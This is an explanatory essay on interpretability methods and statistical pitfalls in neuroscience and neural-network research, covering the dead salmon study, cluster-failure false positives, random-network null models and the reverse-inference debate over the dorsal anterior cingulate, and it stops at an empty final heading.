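# How often claims about the inner workings of neural networks are overturned, compared with neuroscience

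## What these claims say, and what it means to overturn one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and the computation they carry out. The field exists because developers design the training procedure but don't write the mechanism it produces. Cognitive neuroscience likewise tries to explain how the brain's regions, cells and connections produce perception, memory, language and movement. Researchers in both fields publish claims of the form "this part does that", and later work in both has forced them to withdraw or rewrite some of those claims.

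Several groups have compared the two fields. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that interpretability researchers are running into problems that neuroscientists have already worked through, above all the habit of treating locating a part as explaining it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that both brains and networks need to be studied at the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system computes, by what algorithm, and in which physical parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers in both fields get stuck at the same steps between observation and mechanism, and offer five principles for taking those steps. All three papers propose ways to reason, and their examples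 illustrate those proposals, so they don't show how often claims fail.

### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Subject-verb agreement is a simple example. A competent model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both, so matching the verb to it would give the wrong verb in the second.

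Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that list, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. The numbers that any part produces while processing one input are its activations. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

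where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream once attention has added its share. Since each component adds to a shared total, a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed.

The attention term comes from a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point and adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. In the cabinet sentences, "plural" has to get from the second word to the fifth, and only attention can move it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, and their units are the model's neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads to routers and describes the MLP layers as processing the information the heads deliver.

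Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied verb agreement in pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, so the circuit could involve any of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

### How researchers examine a model

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A researcher collects the activations at the word "cabinet" in a few hundred sentences, labels each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, trains the classifier, and tests it on new sentences. If it does well, the activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, in a form a simple classifier can use.

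Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Yao and colleagues measured the damage with the agreement gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. In pythia-1b, when they replaced the output of one head (head 7 of layer 13) with its average, the average gap fell by 67%, from 3.48 to 1.15.

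Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the plural sentence, saves the head's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the singular sentence. In pythia-1b this moved the gap from +3.48 to −1.25, 68% of the way to the −3.48 that the plural sentence produces. A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Patching between them identifies the parts that make the answer Rome rather than Paris, but misses whatever makes the answer a city.

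A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Yao and colleagues propose a circuit for agreement with ten neurons at the subject, the head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. Ablating the whole circuit removes 78% of the gap, and patching it moves the gap 83% of the way. They call the second number sufficiency. Barez and colleagues use the same word for a stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. This is close to what other papers call faithfulness. Two circuits reported to have "80% sufficiency" may therefore have passed different tests.

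Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations in other units. It learns a large dictionary D and expresses each activation h as a sum of a few dictionary items, h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so that the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using too much of the dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts on which an item is active and name it, perhaps "plural subject". Such an item is a feature. The rewriting loses information. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million items into GPT-4, according to Sharkey and colleagues, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

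### How researchers examine a brain

Lesion studies are the oldest method. They compare people with brain damage, or animals in which experimenters have destroyed some brain tissue, with healthy subjects. Some patients lose language but keep arithmetic, navigation and reasoning, which He and colleagues cite as evidence that these abilities depend on different tissue. Ablation applies the same idea to a model, comparing how it behaves with and without some of its parts.

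Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons are more active. Researchers typically compare two conditions. For example, they show people faces and then objects, and look for regions that respond more to the faces, which is how the fusiform face area got its name. This contrast is a correlation, and inferring a mental process from an active region (reverse inference) requires a further assumption. Researchers can also train a classifier on the pattern of activity across a region, which neuroscientists call decoding and neural network researchers call probing.

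In single-cell recording, researchers put an electrode next to a neuron and map what makes it fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. A later study found a cell that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. Researchers follow the same procedure when they catalogue the inputs that activate a model's neuron or feature.

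Inactivation and stimulation change the brain temporarily. Magnetic pulses through the skull can disturb a region in a human volunteer, and in animals experimenters can silence cells with drugs, or with light after making the cells sensitive to it. Stimulation makes cells fire. Such experiments showed that face-selective neurons are involved in perceiving faces, as Hu and colleagues recount, but not what those neurons compute.

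Neural networks are in one way easier to study than brains, because researchers can rerun the same input, change one number inside the network and then restore it. Neuroscientists mostly cannot yet swap one brain state into another, which would be the counterpart of activation patching. Claims about models might survive better for this reason, but that also depends a lot on how much researchers claim.

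### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that information is present in a network. A successful probe supports only this claim, and doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that the relevant grammatical number became easier to read out after layer 7, yet none of the circuits the researchers ablated there greatly reduced the model's grammatical agreement. They suggest that several circuits may compute the number redundantly. It is also possible that the model makes little use of what the probe detected at that point.

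The next kind of claim is that a part matters, and testing it requires an intervention. The 67% loss in pythia-1b is good evidence of this kind for that head, in that model, on those sentences. Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a head in GPT-2 Small and found none that stood out. Neither result refutes the other, since the models differ. Even within pythia-1b, the claim is true only from a certain point in training. Two heads in layer 15 contributed most early on, and the head in layer 13 became the most important one only by step 18,000 of 143,000, long after the model had learned subject-verb agreement.

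Ablation cannot establish which operation a part performs, because losing any of several different operations could have the same effect. On a test set of regular nouns, for example, ablating a head that tracked a final "s" would look the same as ablating one that tracked grammatical number. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the proposed operation first, then derive what should change under intervention and what should not. Yao and colleagues did something close to this. They found that one of the 256 dimensions of the head's output carries the signal. Patching it moved the gap by 71%, while patching the other 255 had almost no effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, describe the same arrangement in a Gemma model, where one head writes the subject's number into a single direction and later neurons read it from there. Finding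 this arrangement in two models is decent support for the proposed account of what the head does.

The strongest claim is that a circuit is the whole mechanism. Yao and colleagues explicitly do not claim this, because a second head and some neurons at the word "to" also carry the signal, and the first MLP layer may build the number information that their circuit only moves. Circuits are usually incomplete in this way. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Vilas and colleagues require more than a high percentage. In their account, a mechanism includes the parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the result, and many published "mechanisms" identify only the parts.

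*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more formally, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association is at the bottom, intervention is in the middle, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different) are at the top. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next, though papers often make such claims. If a layer's activations predict that a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions, but has not yet found *the* refusal mechanism.

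A stronger claim can fail in more ways, so a field that often claims to have found whole mechanisms will revise a larger share of its claims than a field that reports what information can be decoded, even if both run equally careful experiments.

### Five outcomes

The word "overturned" oversimplifies how later research can affect a claim. In an invented example, a team reports that one attention head in a language model carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb. When they patched the head on 400 sentence pairs, the verb switched between singular and plural. The table lists five things later researchers might find.

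| Outcome | Meaning | What later work finds in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The claim was false or an artefact | A bug made the code patch the whole layer; with the bug fixed, the effect disappears |
| Reinterpreted | The observation stands but its explanation changes | The verb still flips for "keys" but not for "children"; the head tracks a final "s" |
| Narrowed | The claim is true in fewer conditions | The head matters only when other words separate subject and verb |
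| Non-unique | Rival explanations fit as well | A different set of parts passes every test equally well, and no experiment separates the two |
| Held | Later tests support the claim | The effect recurs with new nouns, new sentence types and other researchers' code |

Suppose later work produces both the second and third findings. The patching result replicates perfectly, but the explanation has changed and the range has shrunk. One reader will say that the claim collapsed and another that it basically survived, even though they agree about every experiment. Now take ten such claims. Later work refutes two, reinterprets two, narrows two, shows one to be non-unique and supports three. The share "overturned" is 20% if only refutations count and 70% if every change counts.

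Whether a claim counts as overturned also depends on how strong a version of it one tracks. In the invented case, the weaker claim, "this head matters", still held over a narrower range, but the stronger claim, "this head carries grammatical number", did not hold. A single paper can easily contain both claims, sometimes in the same paragraph.

Authors can do part of this sorting themselves by testing where a claim holds. Yao and colleagues found their circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other kinds. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, ablating the circuit still removed 73% of the gap, and patching it moved the gap 82% of the way. The circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. Because they published this limit with the claim, a later paper that found the same problem would not overturn it.

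Many claims have no outcome because nobody has gone back to test them. They do not count as held, and including them in the denominator of the overturn rate makes a field look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be.

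## Analyses that find structure where there is none

An analysis can return convincing evidence of a mechanism that the system doesn't have. Researchers can check for this with a null model, which is a system known to lack the mechanism. The best-known one in neuroscience is a dead fish. Researchers run the same analysis on the null model and see whether the finding goes away.

### The dead salmon

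In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it what each person was feeling, and looked for places where the signal differed between photographs and rest. fMRI software divides the scanned volume into small boxes called voxels and tests each one separately. The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real difference passes one time in a thousand. Of the 8,064 voxels they tested, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

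Chance alone should produce about 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 false positives. If the voxels were independent, the probability of getting at least one would be

1 − 0.999^8064 ≈ 0.9997

Sixteen is twice the expected number, but neighbouring voxels share noise, especially after the smoothing that researchers routinely apply, so false positives come in clumps. Clumping makes totals well above eight more common and makes the errors look like active regions. A human scan has more voxels, and 130,000 would give about 130 false positives at the same threshold. The threshold still looks strict because p < 0.001 is 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05, and according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* it was the common standard in early fMRI work.

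Bennett and colleagues then applied two corrections. The first limits the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the scan. The simplest way to do this, the Bonferroni method, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. The researchers used a less severe method that allows for the similarity of neighbouring voxels. The second correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. At p < 0.001, about 8 voxels would be expected to pass by chance, and 16 passed in the salmon. About half of those would therefore be false positives, compared with the usual limit of 5%. No voxel survived either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit to 25%.

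Many published studies had skipped this step. In a longer journal version under the same title, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 fMRI papers from 2008 in *NeuroImage* used a correction, as did 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had corrected. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 in which 41% reported no formal correction. Some of the uncorrected findings may well be true, since a strong effect would also pass a strict threshold, but a reader can't tell which ones.

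### False clusters in resting brains

Researchers who do correct often correct by cluster, because real activity usually spans neighbouring voxels. The software keeps every voxel that passes an initial cut-off, such as p < 0.01, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and discards the small clusters. The size limit is set so that chance should produce a larger cluster anywhere in the brain in only 5% of studies. The three most common packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) calculated that limit by assuming that the similarity of noise between two points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve.

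Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether the false-positive rate was really 5%. They analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task with made-up timings, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off. In 3 million analyses, they tested whether a randomly drawn group showed activation or whether two such groups differed. Nobody had done a task, so they counted every significant cluster as false.

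With the lenient cut-off of p < 0.01, most tests found a false cluster in 20 to 40% of analyses, and with p < 0.001 in 5 to 15%. These ranges come from *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a critical letter by the team that maintains AFNI. Testing voxels one at a time kept the rate at or below 5%. Eklund and colleagues traced most of the problem to the assumption that the similarity of noise at two points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, noise at distant points is more alike than the curve predicts, so chance clusters are larger than the software allows for. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the group labels many times and measuring how large the chance clusters get. It kept the false-positive rate at about 5% when comparing two groups.

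Some researchers instead used a rule of thumb that required p < 0.001 in at least ten neighbouring voxels, a volume of 80 cubic millimetres. The cluster in the salmon's brain cavity exceeded that volume, at 81 cubic millimetres. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that with all but one of the software tools, this rule produced a false cluster in 50 to 90% of analyses.

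The 2016 paper drew a lot of criticism, some of it deserved. Its summary questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the whole literature. Nichols withdrew that number within weeks. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols multiplied the 40,000 by the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected at all, the share of those that corrected by cluster, and the share of those that used a cut-off of p = 0.01 or laxer:

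40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

By the same method, about 13,000 papers used no correction, which is arguably the bigger problem. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) gave a second estimate of 2,500 out of 23,000 studies.

Cox and colleagues also objected to the headline figure of "up to 70%" false positives. It came from a single combination of settings, in 40 people from one site (Oulu), and the permutation test itself reached 40% in its worst case. Eklund and colleagues conceded that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a view. Newspapers had blamed a bug in AFNI, but in one example fixing it only reduced the error rate from 31.0% to 27.1%. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) replied that the method fails only with a lenient cut-off, as its theory predicts. *Reevaluating "cluster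 failure" in fMRI* (Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada, 2017), a reanalysis of real task data, mostly supports them. Nearly all clusters obtained with p < 0.001 survived a permutation-based test, but with p < 0.01, only clusters with corrected p-values below 0.00001 reliably did.

Other critics said the made-up tasks were unrealistic. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues tried new ones, including one whose timing differed from person to person, and the error rates did not improve. They also found why the permutation test had failed when looking for activation in a single group. In the Oulu scans, the signal from a large vein at the top of the head happened to follow the made-up timings in many volunteers, so some of the "false" clusters were real signals unrelated to any task.

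None of this refutes any particular fMRI study. Somebody would have to reanalyse the original scans to find out whether an affected result holds, but most laboratories never archived them, so most of these claims will probably never be confirmed or overturned.

### Choosing the best voxels and then measuring them

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that prominent studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. They argued that neither measurement was reliable enough to produce correlations that high. If repeated measurements of one quantity correlate at a, and those of the other at b, the expected correlation between the two quantities as measured is at most √(ab). With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the maximum is about 0.75, and reaching it would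 require a perfect relation between brain activity and personality.

Circular selection can inflate the correlations reported in brain imaging studies. A researcher calculates the correlation in every voxel, keeps the voxels above a threshold, and reports their average correlation. Noise helps those voxels pass the threshold, and the same noise inflates the reported average. In a study of 16 people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.74 to reach p < 0.001 (two-sided), so the average of the selected voxels will be above 0.74 even if the true correlation is 0.3 or zero. Correcting for the number of tests increases the inflation because it makes the threshold stricter.

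Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. With 100 people instead of 16, the correlation needed to pass the threshold in the example drops from 0.74 to 0.32. Yarkoni's simulations suggested that the inflation might be even worse than Vul and colleagues had thought. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) pointed out that the inflation is ordinary selection bias, neither new nor specific to fMRI. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues answered that, as far as they knew, none of the papers they had criticized for the error had turned out to be free of it.

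An inflated correlation may still be real. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 on new data, the region is still related to personality, and the original study was wrong only about how strongly.

The same thing can happen when researchers search thousands of neurons or dictionary items for the one that best tracks a concept. If they report its score on the texts they searched with, the score will be too high. In both fields the remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another.

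### Explanations of random networks

An untrained network has random weights, which makes it a convenient null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of such networks.

Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map can follow the outline of a bird simply because the outline is in the photograph, but a viewer may conclude that the network recognised the bird.

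Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed interpretable. Random layers only partly scramble each token's initial embedding, so an autoencoder could easily learn a feature that is active on one particular word. Being able to name a feature is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned it.

In their own demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an older language model from Google. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe trained on these averages could tell positive from negative sentences better than chance, including sentences it had not seen in training.

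The salmon's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably have shown them in different places. The BERT result, however, should recur with new sentences. Even a BERT with random weights gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, so the average over a sentence keeps an imprecise record of which words were in it. "Terrible" and "wonderful" shift the average in different directions, and the probe learns from the labels which direction goes with which sentiment. The information about words is really in the network, but only the probe has learned how it relates to sentiment.

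### Testing against a null model

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test, which for a probe works like this:

1. Train the probe on the trained network and record its accuracy on held-out data.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including training a new probe.
4. Count the copies that do at least as well as the trained network. If there are k of them, then p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

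If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 of them match it, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, and an untrained network could easily have produced the result. Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Running more tests requires more networks because, as in the salmon study, each test adds another chance of a false positive. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and uses the Bonferroni method needs p ≤ 0.05/12 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

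Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three properties, with 100 random networks each time.

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | Every layer far better | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better, and by a smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | pythia-160m | Far better | Final layers clearly better |

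For the places, they randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that each token starts with. From the embeddings alone, the probe predicted about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. It still predicted about 38% from the output of the random layers, and slightly more from the output of the trained layers. So pythia-160m learned some geography, but much of it is already in the embeddings. Only the difference between the trained and random layers is evidence that the later layers build a map of the world.

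One can reasonably object to calling all of these results dead salmons. Random networks contain real structure, because they pass on much of what was in their inputs, just as the resting brains contained a real vein. Méloux and colleagues accept that the layers that failed the test for parts of speech do contain the information, but say that much of it was available in the embeddings and would have survived random layers too. Comparing a probe with one trained on a random network, rather than with guessing, separates what the network worked out from what it received. By the same reasoning, the sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The task may be too easy, since a list of the words in a review is often enough to judge its sentiment. A better test would use sentences in which the words alone mislead, such as "not bad at all".

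The right null model depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels, a common control, would not have revealed the problem with the random BERT, because its activations do predict sentiment. Another control rotates the activations at random, which mixes the neurons. This works for a claim about one particular neuron, but it cannot test whether a layer contains some information, because a linear probe can undo the rotation.

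Claims based on interventions are less vulnerable to this problem. A random network has no systematic preference for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", so it has no agreement gap for an ablation to remove. However, Sutter and colleagues (2025, cited by Méloux and colleagues) proved that existing intervention-based methods for matching a network's internals to a proposed algorithm can find a match in a random network.

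### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues have revised their paper since December 2025 and now distinguish four kinds of failure. Estimation error comes from limited data, so another sample would give a different answer. The salmon is an example. Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when a researcher looks for one direction that encodes a concept but the network stores it in another form. The bell-shaped curve assumed in the fMRI software was a similar mistake about the noise. Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit the evidence equally well. The fourth kind is a mismatch between measure and claim, as when a researcher correctly measures how much a component affects the output and then claims that the mechanism is located there.

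They argue that non-identifiability causes most of these problems. That doesn't seem right for the random BERT, which looks more like a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The probe's accuracy is well defined, and they measured it properly, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of what BERT had learned. Collecting more sentences would not correct that mistake.

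## Naming a part from what activates it

A region or neuron can be truly active, in a brain or network that has learned something, and still get the wrong name. Names often rest on reverse inference, and in 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of it. The argument goes like this:

1. In this study, region Z was active.
2. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people used mental process X.
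3. So the people in this study were using process X.

In one of Poldrack's examples, people in a scanner played a money game and could punish partners who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum was active when they punished them. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers concluded that punishing cheaters is rewarding. Another team found that the striatum was more active in rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

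The argument is not deductively valid. Wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because sprinklers also make grass wet. Similarly, steps 1 and 2 would prove step 3 only if nothing except X activated Z. They may still be evidence for step 3, and Poldrack worked out how strong that evidence is.

### The Broca's area calculation

Poldrack wrote the inference as Bayes' rule. If X means that the person is using the process and Z means that the region is active, then

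P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task involves X before anyone looks at the scan. The rule is easier to use with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last ratio is the Bayes factor, which measures how selective the region is. If the region is active just as often without process X as with it, the ratio is 1 and the scan provides no evidence about X, however often X activates the region.

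Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He used the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the region and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
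| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, or 8.5%. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.191 / 0.085 ≈ 2.3. Someone who gave a task a 50% chance of involving language should raise that to 69% on seeing the region active. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and anything above 10 is strong.

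A starting probability of 50% is generous, because researchers tend to use reverse inference when a region is unexpectedly active in a task that nobody designed to involve the process they infer. If the starting probability is 10%, the same activity raises it only to 20%.

Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube around the same point and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. The region that researchers often treat as Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so many published inferences about it probably rest on weaker evidence than Poldrack's main example.

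These numbers are limited because the database reflects what researchers chose to study, and because it sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", while most reverse inferences concern something narrower. Poldrack suggested supporting a reverse inference with other evidence that raises the prior probability that the mental process was involved. For instance, researchers studying moral dilemmas inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engaged people's emotions more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of pushing someone to their death than to reject it, and they interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict.

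### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate a pain region?

Researchers have linked the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, to conflict monitoring, working memory, emotion, pain and several other functions. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that the confusion over what the region does came from using the wrong probability. Earlier studies had shown that many tasks activate the region, which concerns how likely it is to be active during a given task. Finding out what its activity means requires the reverse probability, which is how likely it is that someone is doing a given task when the region is active.

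Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, an automatically compiled database that then covered 10,903 published fMRI studies. It records the brain coordinates each paper reports and the words the paper uses often, so researchers can calculate how strongly a word such as "pain" is associated with activity at a location. Lieberman and Eisenberger picked eight evenly spaced points in the region and compared "pain" with "executive", "conflict" and "salience" (how much something stands out). "Pain" was significantly associated with activity at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. Among the database's several hundred psychological terms, "pain" had the highest z-score at six points.

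Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, responded within days in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). Yarkoni agreed that parts of the region are active more often in pain studies than in many others, and had said so in print in 2011, but objected to the word "selective". Three rival terms were too few to establish selectivity, and they left out accounts in which the region handles fear, learning about value, or control of the heart and other organs. Yarkoni checked the whole region instead of eight points and found significant associations with several of these.

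Yarkoni also objected to ranking terms by z-score, which measures confidence that an association is not zero and grows with the amount of data. If two associations are equally strong but one has four times as many studies behind it, its z-score will be about twice as high. The amount of data cannot fully explain the ranking here, since "executive" appeared in more studies than "pain" (531 against 410) and still ranked lower. But when Yarkoni ranked terms by the strength of the association, some other term ranked above "pain" at most places in the region. At one point "experiencing" came first (86%), followed by "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%).

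Those percentages are values of P(X | Z), and they are high because Neurosynth set the prior for every term at 50%. In the database itself, only about 3.5% of studies used the word "pain". Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, recalculated the probabilities with that prior, and most of the region came out at 10% or less. Bayes' rule shows why the two sets of numbers differ so much. A probability of 75% from a 50% prior means a Bayes factor of 3. Applied to a prior of 3.5%, the same factor gives

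odds = (0.035 / 0.965) × 3 ≈ 0.109, so P(X | Z) ≈ 10%

Neither prior is right for a particular experiment. A researcher burning volunteers' forearms can start with a probability of pain near 100%, and one showing them photographs of houses can start near zero. Yarkoni concluded that activity in the region alone is almost no evidence of whether a person is in pain.

One of Yarkoni's arguments proves less than it seems to. With the database's own frequencies as priors, the most probable term given activity in the region was "motor", well ahead of "pain". But "motor" appeared in 18% of all studies, so it would still be more probable than "pain", at 10%, even if activity in the region had nothing to do with movement. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers confuse how probable a process is after the scan with how much the scan raised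 that probability. Selectivity is about the second. The rankings with a 50% prior do measure it, because with equal priors the term with the largest Bayes factor also has the highest probability. "Pain" lost most of those rankings too.

Lieberman and Eisenberger defended themselves by distinguishing two senses of "selective". In the strong sense, a region is selective for pain if only pain activates it. In the weak sense, it is selective if pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest do. They said they had meant the weak sense, which is a much smaller claim than their title makes because it depends on which other terms one finds interesting.

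Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, then replied in the same journal with *Pain in the ACC?*. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be highly selective for pain and listed the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it. Instead of relying on word counts, they sorted the first 240 by hand according to what each had studied. Of these, 12% were about pain, half about cognition, and a fifth about social or emotional processes. They also cited single-neuron recordings in which only a small minority of the region's cells responded to pain.

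The region could still be involved in pain despite the 12% figure, as Wager and colleagues say. If about 3.5% of all fMRI studies concern pain, then 12% is more than three times the usual share. The comparison is rough, because one number comes from counting words and the other from sorting studies by hand. Some of the excess may also arise because experimenters can cause strong pain more easily than strong fear. A hot metal plate hurts nearly everyone, while a photograph of a snarling dog frightens most volunteers only a little. As Yarkoni noted, a region equally involved in pain and fear would look like a pain region if experimenters always used strong pain and weak fear.

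So the region's association with pain held up, but the claim that it is selective for pain, as most readers would have understood it, was refuted. Lieberman and colleagues defended the claim again in 2016.

In 2003 Eisenberger and Lieberman reported that being left out of a game activated the dorsal anterior cingulate, and concluded that social rejection and physical pain share brain mechanisms. In 2015 they complained that other researchers often mislabelled a neighbouring motor area as the cingulate, and cited Yarkoni's own 2011 paper as an example. Yarkoni admitted the mistake, then looked up the coordinates from the 2003 study. They were also in the motor area, at a point where Neurosynth showed no significant association with pain.

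### When the task narrows the alternatives

Reverse inference has defenders, including Florian Hutzler (2014), who argued that it can work well if one calculates the probabilities within a single task. Every term in the formula then becomes conditional on the task, so uses of the region that can't occur during that task no longer matter.

Suppose that people memorise a row of pictures either by silently repeating the names or by holding the images in mind. Suppose also that earlier studies of the same task found a certain region active in 60% of groups that repeated names and 10% of groups that pictured the images. The Bayes factor is 6, so activity in the region raises a researcher's confidence that people repeated the names from 50% to 86%. Across all kinds of tasks, the region might be active 30% of the time without silent repetition, because speaking, counting and singing also activate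 it. Using that rate, the factor would be only 2 and the researcher's confidence would rise to 67%. The researcher can ignore singing, however, because nobody sings during the memory task.

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis and objected to how reviewers had begun to use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which Poldrack had never endorsed. But researchers seldom have earlier data from a very similar task. They mostly use reverse inference when studying something new, where they don't know what to expect and the list of alternatives is long and possibly incomplete. I think that Hutzler shows when the inference is sound, and that the striatum studies were not such a case.

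Reverse inference also has a more modest use, which is to find hypotheses worth testing. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish this from using it to justify a belief. One team used Neurosynth to look up which terms went with each part of the striatum, and found working memory and arithmetic associated with a part that researchers had mostly connected with reward. An association like this needs only a modest Bayes factor to be useful as a suggestion for the next experiment.

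### What decoding adds

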